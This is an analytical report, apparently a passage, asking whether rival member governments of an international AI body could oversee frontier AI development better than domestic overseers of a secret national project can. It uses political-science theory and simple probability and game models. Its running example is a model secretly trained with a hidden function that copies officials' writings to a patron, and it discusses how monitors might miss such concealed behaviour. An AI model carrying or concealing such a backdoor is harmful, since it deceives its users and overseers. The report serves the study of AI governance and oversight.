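# Can rival governments hold an international AI body to account better than citizens can hold a secret national project?

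## The two kinds of accountability and what is being compared

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. One government could take over this work through a national classified project, building the systems in secret under the oversight of people with security clearances. Several governments could also set up a joint AI body, an organisation that builds frontier AI for its members or supervises those who build it. No such body exists yet, though there are calls for one. One argument for it is that rival members, states that expect to lose if another member gains power through the body, would watch it more closely than legislators and inspectors watch their own government's secret project. The objection is that voters, courts and the press would lose their direct means of enforcing accountability, and that rivals can also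 strike bargains or deadlock.

Suppose the director of a frontier project tells six engineers to train a hidden behaviour into a model that several ministries are about to adopt. The model will do its ordinary work but also send the director's political patron copies of what officials write.

In a national classified project, the people best placed to find out about the order are other cleared staff, an inspector inside the department and the few legislators on an oversight committee. They can ask for documents, threaten the budget or send the case to a prosecutor. Voters hear of the order only if someone leaks it to reporters. In a joint AI body, engineers on loan from other member governments might work in the same building, and each government might have a seat on the governing board. The board could dismiss the director, and a member could withhold its money or leave. Ordinary citizens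 would mostly have to work through their own governments. If the patron leads the country where the computers are, dismissing the director may not end the copying.

### What accountability consists of

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) call one party accountable to another when the second has the right to hold the first to a set of standards, judge whether it has met them and impose a sanction if it has not. This also requires information, so accountability has four parts, which are standards, information, judgment and sanction. In the case of the six engineers, the standard might be a clause in the project's charter that forbids concealed functions. The information would be training records and whatever the engineers say under questioning. The judgment would be a finding by a committee or board, and the sanction could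 be anything from dismissal to prosecution.

Both sides must also recognise the standards and the right of one to judge the other, so the definition excludes plain coercion. In an earlier draft of the same article, Grant and Keohane (2004) illustrated this with the case of Slobodan Milosevic, the former president of Serbia. By their definition, NATO's 1999 war punished Serbia without holding anyone to account, while the election Milosevic lost and his later trial in The Hague did hold him to account.

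*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) divides accountability into stages. An actor informs a forum, such as a minister, a court or an audit office, about its conduct. The forum asks questions and passes judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A project that posted its safety records online would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if a particular forum examined them and could bring about consequences. Bovens allows a third party to impose those consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and parliament punishes it.

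The penalty also has to be real. Keohane (2003) observed in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* that Stalin was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, but a deputy who tried to hold him to account would not have survived long. Keohane treats accountability as a matter of degree. Those who ask the questions may not know what to ask for, they may get partial answers, and a penalty often harms the party that imposes it. This last problem is serious for AI, and it makes formal powers a poor guide to how often anyone will use them. A member that leaves a joint body may lose access to the models, and a legislature that cuts off a secret project may fear that it is giving the lead to a foreign power.

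### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal

The distinction between vertical and horizontal accountability comes from the study of new democracies. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, Guillermo O'Donnell (1998) sought to explain why many countries, including most of Latin America, held fair elections but had little else to restrain their presidents. Vertical accountability makes officials answer to citizens through elections and through the freedoms of speech, press and association, which let people denounce wrongdoing between elections. Horizontal accountability depends on state agencies with the legal power, will and practical ability to act against unlawful conduct by other state agencies. These agencies include legislatures, courts, ombudsmen and accounting offices, and their action can range from routine oversight to impeachment.

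Such agencies seldom succeed alone. An auditor's findings usually need a court, or a legislature willing to impeach, and O'Donnell thought leaders such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Boris Yeltsin in Russia were skilled at dividing and breaking up these networks of institutions. He also held that public opinion can be crucial to pursuing horizontal accountability, which therefore depends to a significant degree on the vertical kind. The dependence may be looser than he thought. *Delegative Democracy Revisited*, a later reassessment of his work, describes Latin American democracies in which horizontal accountability seems to have grown stronger and vertical accountability then eroded, leading to a crisis of representation close to what critics of a joint AI body fear.

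Applying these terms to states in an international body stretches them. O'Donnell was writing about agencies inside a single state, and he expressly set aside the economic conditions that a government accepts in agreements with international agencies. Member governments also create a joint body, fund it and give it its task, which makes them its principals (the parties that delegate) and makes the body their agent (the party that carries out the task and may pursue ends of its own). Bovens uses "vertical" for any forum with formal power over an actor, so a board of governments supervising the staff would be vertical, and only equals monitoring one another would be horizontal. The wider use has some precedent. The United Nations applies "horizontal accountability" to peer review and peer pressure between states in development cooperation, where most commitments are voluntary.

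Courts are also hard to classify. O'Donnell counts them as horizontal, but a lawsuit is one of the few ways a single citizen can hold a government to account directly. In this report, horizontal accountability means member governments watching and penalising the joint body and one another. Vertical accountability means answerability to citizens through elections, a free press and the lawsuits they bring. The inspectors and legislators with security clearance who oversee a national project are horizontal in O'Donnell's sense, but this report calls their work classified oversight to distinguish it from oversight by member governments.

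Crisp, Moreno and Shugart argue in *The accountability deficit in Latin America* that only principals, not other agents, can hold agents accountable, and that new watchdog agencies would be unnecessary if voters could and would punish misdeeds. If they are right, classified oversight of a secret national project has a built-in weakness, because the inspector and the project director are both agents of the same state. The objection does not apply to governments on the board of a joint body when they oversee its staff, because they are the staff's principals, but it does apply when one of those governments is at fault, because no member government is another's principal.

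*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2017), from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, a research group that measures democracy across countries, adds a third direction. It calls oversight by the media and civil society diagonal accountability. Reporters can expose a corrupt politician, but he loses office only if party leaders drop him or voters turn him out, so diagonal accountability works through the other two kinds. The paper's definition covers only national governments, but a story about the six engineers would work in much the same way, because somebody with a vote, a budget or a court order would have to act on it. This report counts the press as part of vertical accountability, bearing in mind that it depends on others to act.

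### Who has the right to judge

Member governments and citizens also rest their claims on different grounds. Grant and Keohane describe two long-standing models of who may hold the powerful to account. The participation model gives that right to the people whom the decisions affect, while the delegation model gives it to those who entrusted the officials with power. In the strict form of participation, officials carry out the people's instructions; in the looser form, a leader may act first and seek approval at the polls. Under strict delegation, an official is an agent bound to the principal's wishes. Under looser delegation, the official is a trustee who uses his own judgment within the duties of an office, as a judge does.

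A national election satisfies both models at once, because voters hand over the power and then live under it. In world politics, those who grant power and those affected by it can be different groups. Governments created and fund the World Bank, and it answers to them, above all to the United States Treasury. The poor people affected by its loans have no comparable way to hold it to account. Giving that right to everyone affected would not easily solve this. On that principle, Grant and Keohane remark, anyone who buys gasoline could claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. There is also no world public with agreed membership and its own institutions.

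A joint AI body would probably do well by the delegation model and poorly by the participation model. A national project in a democracy has the advantage that the same voters authorise it and feel some of its effects, although secrecy denies them much of the information they would need to judge it. This advantage also doesn't extend to people in other countries. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic states are biased in how they treat noncitizens, and that the mechanisms that make a government responsive to its own people can work against everyone else. For example, voters at home might not mind if the order to the six engineers concerned a model for foreign ministries.

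Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms by which someone in world politics holds someone else to account.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Who answers | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Subordinate officials | Lost career prospects | Authority of the UN Secretary-General |
| Supervisory | States | A multilateral organisation and its head | Limits on action, loss of office | Executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
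| Fiscal | Funders | The agency they fund | Budget cuts | Withholding of UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Officials and agencies | From narrower authority to criminal punishment | International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Firms and governments | Dearer capital, or none | Refusal of capital markets to finance developing countries during world financial crises |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Weaker ties and less support | A marine certification body's check on Greenpeace's dispute with Shell |
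| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Individuals and agencies | Lost prestige | Damage to American "soft power" from acting alone |

Supervisory and fiscal accountability would be the main constraints on a joint AI body. Market pressure would have little effect on an organisation funded by governments, and reputational pressure needs publicity, which a secret project deliberately avoids. Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on multilateral organisations as strong and think such organisations are generally more accountable than firms, campaigning groups and nondemocratic states, though they don't claim that the mechanisms work very well. They based this rating on bodies such as the World Bank, the IMF and the World Trade Organization, which mainly deal with loans and trade rules. None of these bodies builds a secret technology, so the rating applies to AI only with caution.

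### Consent beforehand, answers afterwards

Accountability, as Grant and Keohane define it, always operates after the fact. Checks and balances work earlier, because a decision takes effect only if actors with different institutional interests cooperate in making it. An American president's veto is a check, for example, while impeachment is a form of accountability. Grant and Keohane also describe "negotiation constraints", which arise wherever parties with overlapping responsibilities have to compromise to get anything done.

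A joint AI body could have both checks and accountability. A rule that no model leaves the building until four of five members have signed is a check. The right to inspect the training records a month later, and to dismiss the director over what they contain, is accountability. The distinction is somewhat less clear in practice, because fear of a later penalty deters people in advance, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* allows that a forum can monitor conduct as it happens.

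The timing of accountability matters more for AI than for a development loan. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the model, and a later ruling can't undo that. Someone who uses a model secretly might even gain power over the people who would have punished him. These risks are a reason to want members' consent beforehand, but a member that can block an abuse can also block an urgent repair.

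In both cases much depends on who the members are. Grant and Keohane, writing about informal networks of officials from different governments, say that constraint requires diversity among the parties. They think collusion is more likely without it. In a joint AI body, collusion would mean that the governments overseeing it agree to stay silent about an abuse because each gains from it.

### The staff and the dominant member

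The order to the engineers might come from the body's own director or from a government behind the director, and a remedy for one may be useless against the other. Andonova (2025), in *The scope of accountability of international organisations*, points out that the founding instruments give supervisory authority only to member states and their forums. International organisations are likely to answer most to the members with the political and financial power to demand an explanation and to follow it up through funding, withdrawal or senior appointments.

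This is fairly good news for restraining the staff but bad news for restraining a dominant member, one whose votes, territory or technology would let it direct the body alone. The more reliably the staff answer to the most powerful member, the more easily that member can use them for its own ends. Andonova expects strong accountability to a few powerful members to reduce weaker members' access, particularly where their aims compete. She also gives a counterexample, the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which has the backing of powerful shareholders and gives outsiders a way to raise grievances.

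Grant and Keohane's strong rating of multilateral organisations does not extend to the leading states inside them. In their view, peers and reputation are the only outside forces that consistently constrain very powerful democracies. Negotiation constrains a state less on any single issue as its power grows.

A national classified project has the same division in a simpler form, between the staff and the government that owns the project and is in effect its only member. An inspector who reports to a minister can investigate the six engineers. If the minister gave the order, legislators, courts and voters have to hold the minister to account, assuming they hear of it.

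Even among the staff it may be hard to say whom to punish. Bovens describes a problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Outsiders can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to their part. If a model has a concealed behaviour, one engineer may have written the training data, another run the training and a third approved the test results, and perhaps only one of them knew the purpose.

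### Three arrangements and four tests

The comparison needs three arrangements: a classified national project as the baseline, a joint body of allies, and a joint body that includes adversaries. The two joint bodies are separate cases because they have different strengths. Allies already share secrets and expect to gain together, which makes access easier to grant but gives each government less reason to look for wrongdoing. Adversaries would have strong reasons to look for it, but equally strong reasons to hide their own secrets, make false accusations, and overlook one another's violations in exchange for the same treatment. The two cases overlap, since allies also compete, and an ally with most of the computers may be as hard to restrain as an adversary.

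In any of the three, four things have to go right before the order to the engineers comes to nothing.

Someone has to notice the abuse. To do so, they need access to the training records or to the people who made them, and enough skill to recognise a concealed behaviour, which may not appear in ordinary use.

Both kinds of accountability work only if whoever notices a problem reports it. An engineer on a secret national project may fear prison for doing so, and a government in an international body may prefer to keep the knowledge for bargaining.

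The people who receive the report have to believe it. A rival's accusation is easy to dismiss as propaganda. A legislator with a clearance may have better evidence but no lawful way to show it to anyone outside the classified briefing.

Someone also has to stop the abuse in time. A board vote or a prosecutor's warrant may be enough to stop a director. To stop a government that has the computers on its own soil, the other members would need to control something it cannot easily replace, such as the supply of chips or part of the weights.

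## Theory: why distrustful governments might notice and expose abuses

The argument for rival oversight is that a member government of a joint AI body would have four advantages in exposing abuses: motive, access, competence and independence. It would look for abuses because it fears that another member will use the models against it. Its own engineers would work in the building, and experts and intelligence services at home would help it understand what those engineers find. Its officials would take no orders from the government under suspicion.

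Suppose that the patron behind the order to the six engineers leads country A, and that one of the six is on loan from country B, whose ministries are about to adopt the model. B would lose a great deal if the model had a hidden function that sent official papers to A. Its engineer can read the training data, and if something looks odd, she can ask colleagues at home what it means. A's leader can't end her career for asking. B needs this motive, access, expertise and protection all at once. If the director gives the job only to engineers from A, B's fear and expertise are of little use. Members can partly fill one another's gaps. For example, a small state with no AI researchers might take its suspicions to a better-equipped partner it trusts.

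### Fear as a motive

James Madison made the classic case for using rivalry in this way in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defense of the proposed American constitution. He argued that if external safeguards proved inadequate, each branch of government could be kept within its limits by giving the officials of every branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. An official who guards the powers of his own post then also protects the public, whatever his character.

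Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing and paying the members of the others, because an official who depends on another branch for his salary is independent only in name. By this standard, the engineer from B is independent of the joint body as long as B appoints, pays and promotes her. She would be less independent if she took a permanent post there and the director decided her next promotion. An inspector in a national classified project is similarly less independent if the minister whose department he inspects can dismiss him.

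Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and treated rivalry among officials as an additional precaution. A joint AI body that relied on rival governments and cut voters out would lack what he considered the main control. He was also writing about the branches of one government, so supporters of a national project can cite him too. An opposition party in the legislature has its own reasons to look for wrongdoing in a president's secret programme, provided its members have access to it.

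*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to AI. Forethought uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will fear that the others could disempower it, and so the members will probably insist on checks and balances. In addition, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

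A companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why the fear could be strong. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might gain such a lead that its governing board became a world government in practice. Forethought considers this possibility worth taking seriously, and governments that agreed would have strong reason to watch one another. If one turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

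To illustrate the median argument, suppose that one democratic leader in ten would take the chance to rule without limits. A national project then has a 0.1 probability of being led by such a person. In a body of five members with equal votes, the median leader is a would-be autocrat only if at least three of the five are. If the five are independent of one another, the probability is 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, or about 0.009, which is less than a tenth of the national project's risk.

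However, the calculation depends on fragile assumptions. Democracies can drift towards authoritarianism at the same time and for the same reasons, which would make the five leaders less independent than the formula assumes. The median leader also wouldn't determine the outcome if one member could outvote the rest, which Forethought's proposed voting rules would allow on ordinary matters.

Forethought's two reasons also partly conflict. Fear is strongest between adversaries, but the median argument depends on a group whose leaders mostly dislike autocracy. Forethought prefers democracies, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. Members from those countries would be safer, but they might watch one another less closely. Forethought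 describes both notes as work in progress, and they contain reasoning about incentives but no test of how such a coalition would behave.

### Patrols and alarms

A government with a motive to look for abuses also needs a way to find them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the standard account of how busy overseers find things out, distinguishes "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On patrol, legislators themselves look for misconduct in government agencies. With fire alarms, they rely on people outside the agency to complain, and use administrative procedures to let them do so. Alarms are less work for the legislature, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better in the first place. A legislature that seems passive may therefore still be in control.

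The people whom a classified project might harm usually can't raise the alarm, because they don't know what it is doing. Its overseers therefore have to look for abuses themselves, with whatever time and staff they have. In a joint AI body, some of those who stand to lose would be member governments, which could raise the alarm because they are already inside. Each member could also look for abuses itself, as one of the governments the body answers to.

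But reporting an abuse helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it. Congress can act on reports about an American agency, and a joint body's governing board could act on reports about the body's staff. If a dominant member is behind the abuse, a report can only warn the other members.

Overseers also need to understand what they see. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that a legislator can learn about an agency by watching it directly, asking the agency or asking a knowledgeable third party. Watching takes time, the agency may withhold what it knows, and the third party may lie for its own ends. A legislature that can't tell useful actions from harmful ones has in effect given up its authority, even if it keeps every formal power to reward and punish.

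This is a serious danger with AI, because an overseer who reads only summaries of test results would probably miss a concealed behaviour. A member with its own AI researchers would not have to rely on the body's account. That advantage might not last if members ban frontier training outside the project, as Forethought wants. After a few years of such a ban, most people who understood the newest models might work for the project, and member governments would then struggle to find independent experts.

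### What five watchers add

Suppose each of five members has a 0.3 chance of noticing a particular abuse, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one notices is about 0.83. A single committee as good as any one member would have only a 0.3 chance. These numbers are invented too, and they show only how quickly the chance of detection rises with more independent watchers.

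Real members would be less independent. They might read the same logs, run the same tests and rely on the same few specialists, so an engineer who fooled one could fool them all. They might also be indifferent to the same abuses. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) illustrates biased monitoring with students who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high. Similarly, a government would complain about a model that spied on its own ministries, but might not object to one that helped every member government monitor its own citizens or that spied on a country outside the body. It could also stay silent about other abuses in return for a share of the gains.

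If no member can see or cares about half of all abuses, the chance that at least one of the five notices an abuse falls to half of 0.83, or about 0.42. Adding members can't raise it above 0.5. How this compares with a national committee depends on what the committee overlooks. Legislators who need votes might care a good deal about surveillance of citizens, in which case the committee's chance stays at 0.3 and the joint body's advantage is modest. If the committee overlooks the same abuses as the joint body, its chance falls to 0.15.

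Looking for abuses takes money and uses up goodwill, so each government may also do less of it in the hope that another will do it. If this lowered each member's chance of noticing an abuse from 0.3 to about 0.07, the five together would be no more likely to notice it than the one committee.

Governments that notice a violation may still keep quiet about it. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue from the history of nuclear non-proliferation that publicizing violations can weaken an international order, because states learn that violations are more common than they had thought and find each one more threatening. Governments that understand this reveal what they know selectively. In a joint AI body, a member might reasonably worry that exposing a hidden function in one model would lead the other members to suspect every model and start building their own.

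| Assumption | Five members | One committee |
|---|---|---|
| Each watcher notices with probability 0.3, independently | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Half of abuses are invisible or unimportant to the members only | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Half of abuses are invisible or unimportant to everyone | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| As above, and a watcher that notices reports only half the time | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Members leave the work to one another, and each notices with probability 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

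The five members still do better under most of these assumptions, but their advantage ranges from very large to none. It depends mainly on how differently the members look for abuses and how much they care about finding them, and less on how many members there are.

### Crying wolf

Adding members makes false alarms more likely, just as it does correct ones. If each of five members has a 0.1 chance of raising an alarm in a year when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. A board that halted training at every accusation would often do so needlessly, and would probably learn to ignore accusations.

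A five-member board that requires corroboration would catch more abuses than a single committee and act on fewer false alarms, as long as its members' mistakes are honest and independent. If the board acts only when two or more members independently raise the alarm, it catches an abuse with probability 0.47 and acts on a false alarm with probability 0.08. The single committee, with the same error rates as one member, catches an abuse with probability 0.30 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.10.

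Rivals may also make false accusations to slow a competitor or to win a concession on something else. Cameron and Gordon describe a milder form of this problem in American courts. A judge on an appeals panel can alert the Supreme Court to a bad decision by dissenting from it. But a judge whose views are too extreme may dissent over flaws so minor that the Court would rather let them pass, and the Court may then start ignoring her dissents.

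Lupia and McCubbins built a formal model of when an overseer should believe such a report. In the model, a legislature must choose between an agency's proposal and the existing policy without knowing which is closer to what it wants. An informed party says the proposal is better or worse, but may be lying. A separate check then reveals the truth with some probability, *v*, and an informed party that lied is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation before it decides.

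In a model where a legislature relies on an informed party's report, the legislature can learn from the report only if at least one of four conditions holds: lying carries a penalty, an informed person has taken a visible action that required some sacrifice, the informed party wants much the same things as the legislature, or there is some chance the report will be checked. Between rivals, similar aims are the condition most likely to be missing. A legislature that knows the informed party wants the opposite of what it wants can treat the report as uninformative, even if it is true, unless one of the other three conditions holds. This supports the objection that other governments will discount an accusation from an enemy, but it also suggests that those three conditions could make them take it seriously.

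One way to deter false accusations is to make them likely to be exposed. Suppose B would gain 10 if the board believed a false accusation against A, and lose 10 if a check exposed it. If *v*, the chance of exposure, is 0.3, B's expected gain is 7 and its expected loss is 3, so it benefits from lying. If *v* is 0.6, the expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 6, so it doesn't. A larger gain from lying requires a higher chance of exposure or a heavier penalty, and B could gain a great deal by halting a rival's best model. B can also make its accusation more believable by accepting a loss itself. If it stopped using the joint body's models in its own ministries, the other members would have more reason to believe it than if it only made a speech.

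Rivalry between governments can act as a check on abuse. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that a legislature make adversaries compete as sources of information, because each would gladly ruin the other's reputation for honesty. If one government on an international board lies about another, the accused government's allies have a strong reason to prove it. They can do so only if they see the same records as the accuser, so equal access matters as much as rivalry.

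It also requires evidence that others can easily check. Cameron and Gordon conclude that an election challenger, who gains from the incumbent's fall much as B gains from A's, can be a very informative source for voters, but only if they can verify the charges with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the evidence fake and many voters disregard it. Evidence about AI could be easy or hard to check. If B's engineer has found the input that sets off the hidden copying, every member can try it on the model and see what happens, but if B's case rests on an intercepted message, the other members have to take B's word for it.

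### Findings that opponents endorse

Outsiders can learn more from a finding that opposed governments reach together than from one government's accusation. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that powerful states seek the approval of international organisations before using force, even though they could often act alone, because approval gives others information about their intentions. This works if the organisation's members have diverse interests and together represent the wider world. By accepting delay, limits and scrutiny, the state shows foreign leaders that its aims are restricted. Foreign publics, who know little about the details, can also infer from the approval that the policy isn't simply selfish. A coalition of like-minded states can't offer the same reassurance, because its members would probably have agreed anyway.

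Thompson's main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States supplied the vast majority of the forces, yet it sought UN Security Council resolutions at every stage, and almost forty countries contributed personnel to the coalition. He also cites a January 2003 poll in which two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Both pieces of evidence fit his theory, but they also fit other explanations. For example, Canadians may have distrusted the Bush administration in particular.

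*Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) used American data from 1946 to 2001 to test whether Security Council support counts for more with the public when the Council's views are further from Washington's. It should if people draw conclusions from who is giving the support. Changes in presidential approval around the start of military disputes were significantly larger when a Council with more distant views had passed a supportive resolution.

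The theory behind this result is less secure than the result itself. In *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012) showed that an earlier formal model by Chapman contained errors. One error was that the public in the model drew no conclusions from a leader's choice between acting alone and consulting the institution. In some solutions of the corrected model, the public responds the same way whatever the institution announces. Because the model has many solutions, the correction shows only that the link between an institution's views and its credibility may be absent. It does not affect Chapman's later data on presidential approval.

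All this work concerns approval from states that might have been expected to object. An accusation from a rival is the opposite case, because everyone expects it. By the same logic, a finding against A would be most persuasive if A's friends had signed it, and one in A's favour if it came from A's enemies.

A joint body that includes adversaries is better able to clear innocent members of suspicion. If experts from country B have searched the training records of its rival, country A, and found no abuses, a government outside the body has some reason to believe them. It would have less reason to believe a board made up entirely of A's allies, and less still to believe a committee of A's own legislators.

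### Access for monitors and access for spies

An engineer who can examine a model closely enough to find a hidden function may also be able to copy the methods used to build the model, and perhaps its weights. Forethought lists weaker information security among the possible drawbacks of an international project, because more parties are involved. Governments have reason to take this seriously after the spying through UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. A member that suspects B's engineer of spying will want to keep her away from the most sensitive work, where a hidden function would also do the most damage.

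B's intelligence services have a similar problem when they find something from outside. To convince the board, B may have to reveal an intercepted call or an informant in the director's office, and so lose the source. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that this fear often stops states from revealing other states' violations even when they want to. An international organisation can ease the problem if it can analyse secret evidence and act on it without sharing it widely. This reverses the usual view that such organisations help mainly by making information public. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, similarly concludes that sharing intelligence for arms control is risky for both the agencies and the inspectors, but that verification can't work well without it.

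To test their argument, Carnegie and Carson gathered data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting secrets, member states shared more intelligence with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. This is some of the best evidence that rival governments will report what they know if an institution makes it safe.

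The nuclear precedent may not carry over fully to AI. Satellites may be able to photograph an undeclared nuclear facility, but a hidden function in a model may leave no trace outside the computers that hold it. Evidence would then have to come from informants or intercepted messages, which are among the sources that intelligence services are most reluctant to expose.

However, Carnegie and Carson found that protecting the intelligence states share with an international organisation gives well-informed states subtle leverage over it, since they decide which violations it hears about. In a joint AI body, a member with strong intelligence services could supply evidence against its rivals and withhold evidence against its friends. The secrecy also conflicts with the openness people expect of international organisations. If the board dismissed the director on secret evidence, citizens in the member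 countries would have to accept its judgment without seeing that evidence, much as they do when a security-cleared committee reports on a national project.

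## Theory: collusion, deadlock and control by the strongest member

Suppose the engineer on loan from B finds the hidden function, and experts at home confirm that it copies official papers to A's leader. B's government has proof, but the copying may still continue. B might keep quiet in return for a share of the papers. If B does complain, the director might play the member governments off against one another, or A might veto the repair. A's leader could also call the director and tell him to ignore the board. Economists and political scientists have studied each of these failures, and their theories suggest which abuses rival governments would stop and which they would allow.

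### When silence pays

A government that exposes an abuse gives up whatever it was gaining from it, so its choice depends on the size of those gains and how long it expects them to last. In a simple game that models this choice, repeated every year, five governments know about an abuse, and each gains *s* a year as long as all of them stay silent. A government that exposes the abuse gains *g* once, perhaps in concessions from the wrongdoer or credit with its allies. The abuse then stops, and from the following year the government gains *v* a year, the value to it of the joint body's normal work. Each government values a benefit next year at a fraction *d* of the same benefit this year. A government that is impatient, or that doubts the arrangement will last, has a low *d*.

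Permanent silence is worth *s* + *ds* + *d*²*s* and so on, which adds up to *s*/(1 − *d*). Exposure this year is worth *g* + *dv*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that silence holds if

*s* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*) + *dv*

With invented values of *s* = 4, *g* = 10 and *v* = 1, the right-hand side is 10 − 9*d*, so silence holds once *d* reaches two thirds. A patient government would rather have 4 every year than 10 once. But if the abuse also shifts power to one government's rival, and this cuts that government's gain from silence to 0.5, silence would pay only if *d* were greater than 1, which is impossible. That government always does better by exposing the abuse, and because the collusion needs all five governments, it alone can end it.

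| Situation | *s* | *g* | *v* | Silence holds if *d* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Exposure would wreck the joint body | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The body's normal work is more valuable | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0.86 |
| The accuser has weak proof or no right to publish it | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 (silence always holds) |
| The abuse shifts power to a rival | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Silence never holds |

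The second row corresponds to a fear Carnegie and Carson found in nuclear diplomacy, that publicizing one violation would discredit the whole order. Judging by the third row, members may have more reason to protect a body when they value its honest work.

The condition doesn't include harm to citizens. A government takes that harm into account only if it expects voters to find out and punish it. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year of a leak that reduced the government's payoff by 20, its expected gain from silence would fall from 4 to 2, and the condition would require *d* to be at least 0.89. A free press can therefore help to break up collusion between governments even when it has no access to the joint body.

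Silence can last when the condition holds, but governments won't necessarily choose it. A government that expects another to go public this year gains nothing by waiting, so all five might rush to be first.

The other members could also pay the loser to keep quiet. If *d* is 0.9, a government needs only 1.9 a year to prefer silence. Four governments that gain 4 each could give up 0.35 apiece and raise the fifth from 0.5 to 1.9. But if the stolen papers have made A much stronger, B has to wonder whether A will keep paying. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, argues that countries with attractive alternatives outside an organisation can't credibly promise to follow rules that would severely harm their interests. Weaker countries can make such promises more easily, because they would lose more by breaking them. B would therefore take a large risk by giving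 up power in return for A's promise of future payments.

This implies that rivals will restrain abuses that change their relative power, and tolerate abuses whose gains they can share or whose harms fall on citizens and outsiders. B would likely expose a function that sent B's papers to A, but all five might keep quiet about a function that reported journalists in each member country to that country's government. The prediction would be wrong if governments often exposed abuses that benefited them and hurt only outsiders, or often kept quiet while a rival gained on them.

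### Escaping parliament

Governments may also collude in creating an international body because it frees them from opposition at home. *The New Raison d'État as a Problem for Democracy in World Society* (Wolf, 1999) treats this use of international cooperation as the latest form of *raison d'état*, the old doctrine that the interests of the state justify what its rulers do. Koenig-Archibugi (2004) tested an implication of Wolf's theory by examining how strong European Union governments wanted the institutions of their common foreign and security policy to be. He concluded that "collusive delegation" can be a significant factor in the creation of international arrangements. This is a modest conclusion from one policy area, but foreign and security policy is closer to a secret AI project than trade or fisheries are.

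Public-choice economists, who explain politics by the self-interest of the people in it, see collusion at citizens' expense as a built-in tendency of international organisations. They therefore don't think electing more honest politicians would remove it, but they don't conclude that such organisations are generally undesirable.

Ginsburg, in *International Delegation and State Disaggregation*, uses *Missouri v. Holland*, an American case about migratory birds, to illustrate how a government can escape domestic limits. A lower court had held that Congress could not regulate the hunting of these birds by statute. The federal government then made a treaty that did almost the same thing, and in 1920 the Supreme Court upheld it. Ginsburg concedes that the decision arguably mattered for only about fifteen years, because later rulings would have let Congress pass the same rules as an ordinary law.

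International agreements can also shift power from a legislature to a president, who negotiates them and is better placed to monitor and enforce them. Legislators can at best approve what the president has already agreed. Ginsburg notes that moving policymaking to the European level has strengthened national executives at the expense of parliaments, though some parliaments have responded by giving committees more power to oversee European policy.

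Leaders may be able to avoid a parliamentary vote by cooperating without a treaty. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that states may choose an informal organisation when domestic constraints make a formal one undesirable or unattainable, or when their negotiators are relatively independent and want to stay that way. A joint AI body might therefore begin as an informal agreement between a few heads of government that no parliament would have to ratify.

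A government can also avoid its parliament by classifying a national project, which it can do without foreign partners. A joint body mainly gives ministers another reason to refuse requests for documents, since a minister can say that the files belong to five governments and that four of them object to their release.

Moving a project beyond domestic control can also protect citizens. As Ginsburg notes, a party that wins overwhelming support for long enough can influence who sits on its country's courts and independent regulators. No single country can control an international agency so easily. However, governments can withdraw from international organisations more easily than they can close agencies at home. Ginsburg counts only one American regulatory agency that has ever been abolished, the Interstate Commerce Commission, while many international organisations have become defunct or lost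 members.

### Staff who answer to several governments

A joint body is a case of common agency, in which one agent answers to several principals who want different things. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues call an agent's unwanted independent action "slack". The agent may shirk, by making too little effort, or may shift policy away from what the principal wants and towards its own preferences. A director who neglected to test for hidden functions would be shirking, while one who ordered a hidden function to please a patron would be closer to shifting policy.

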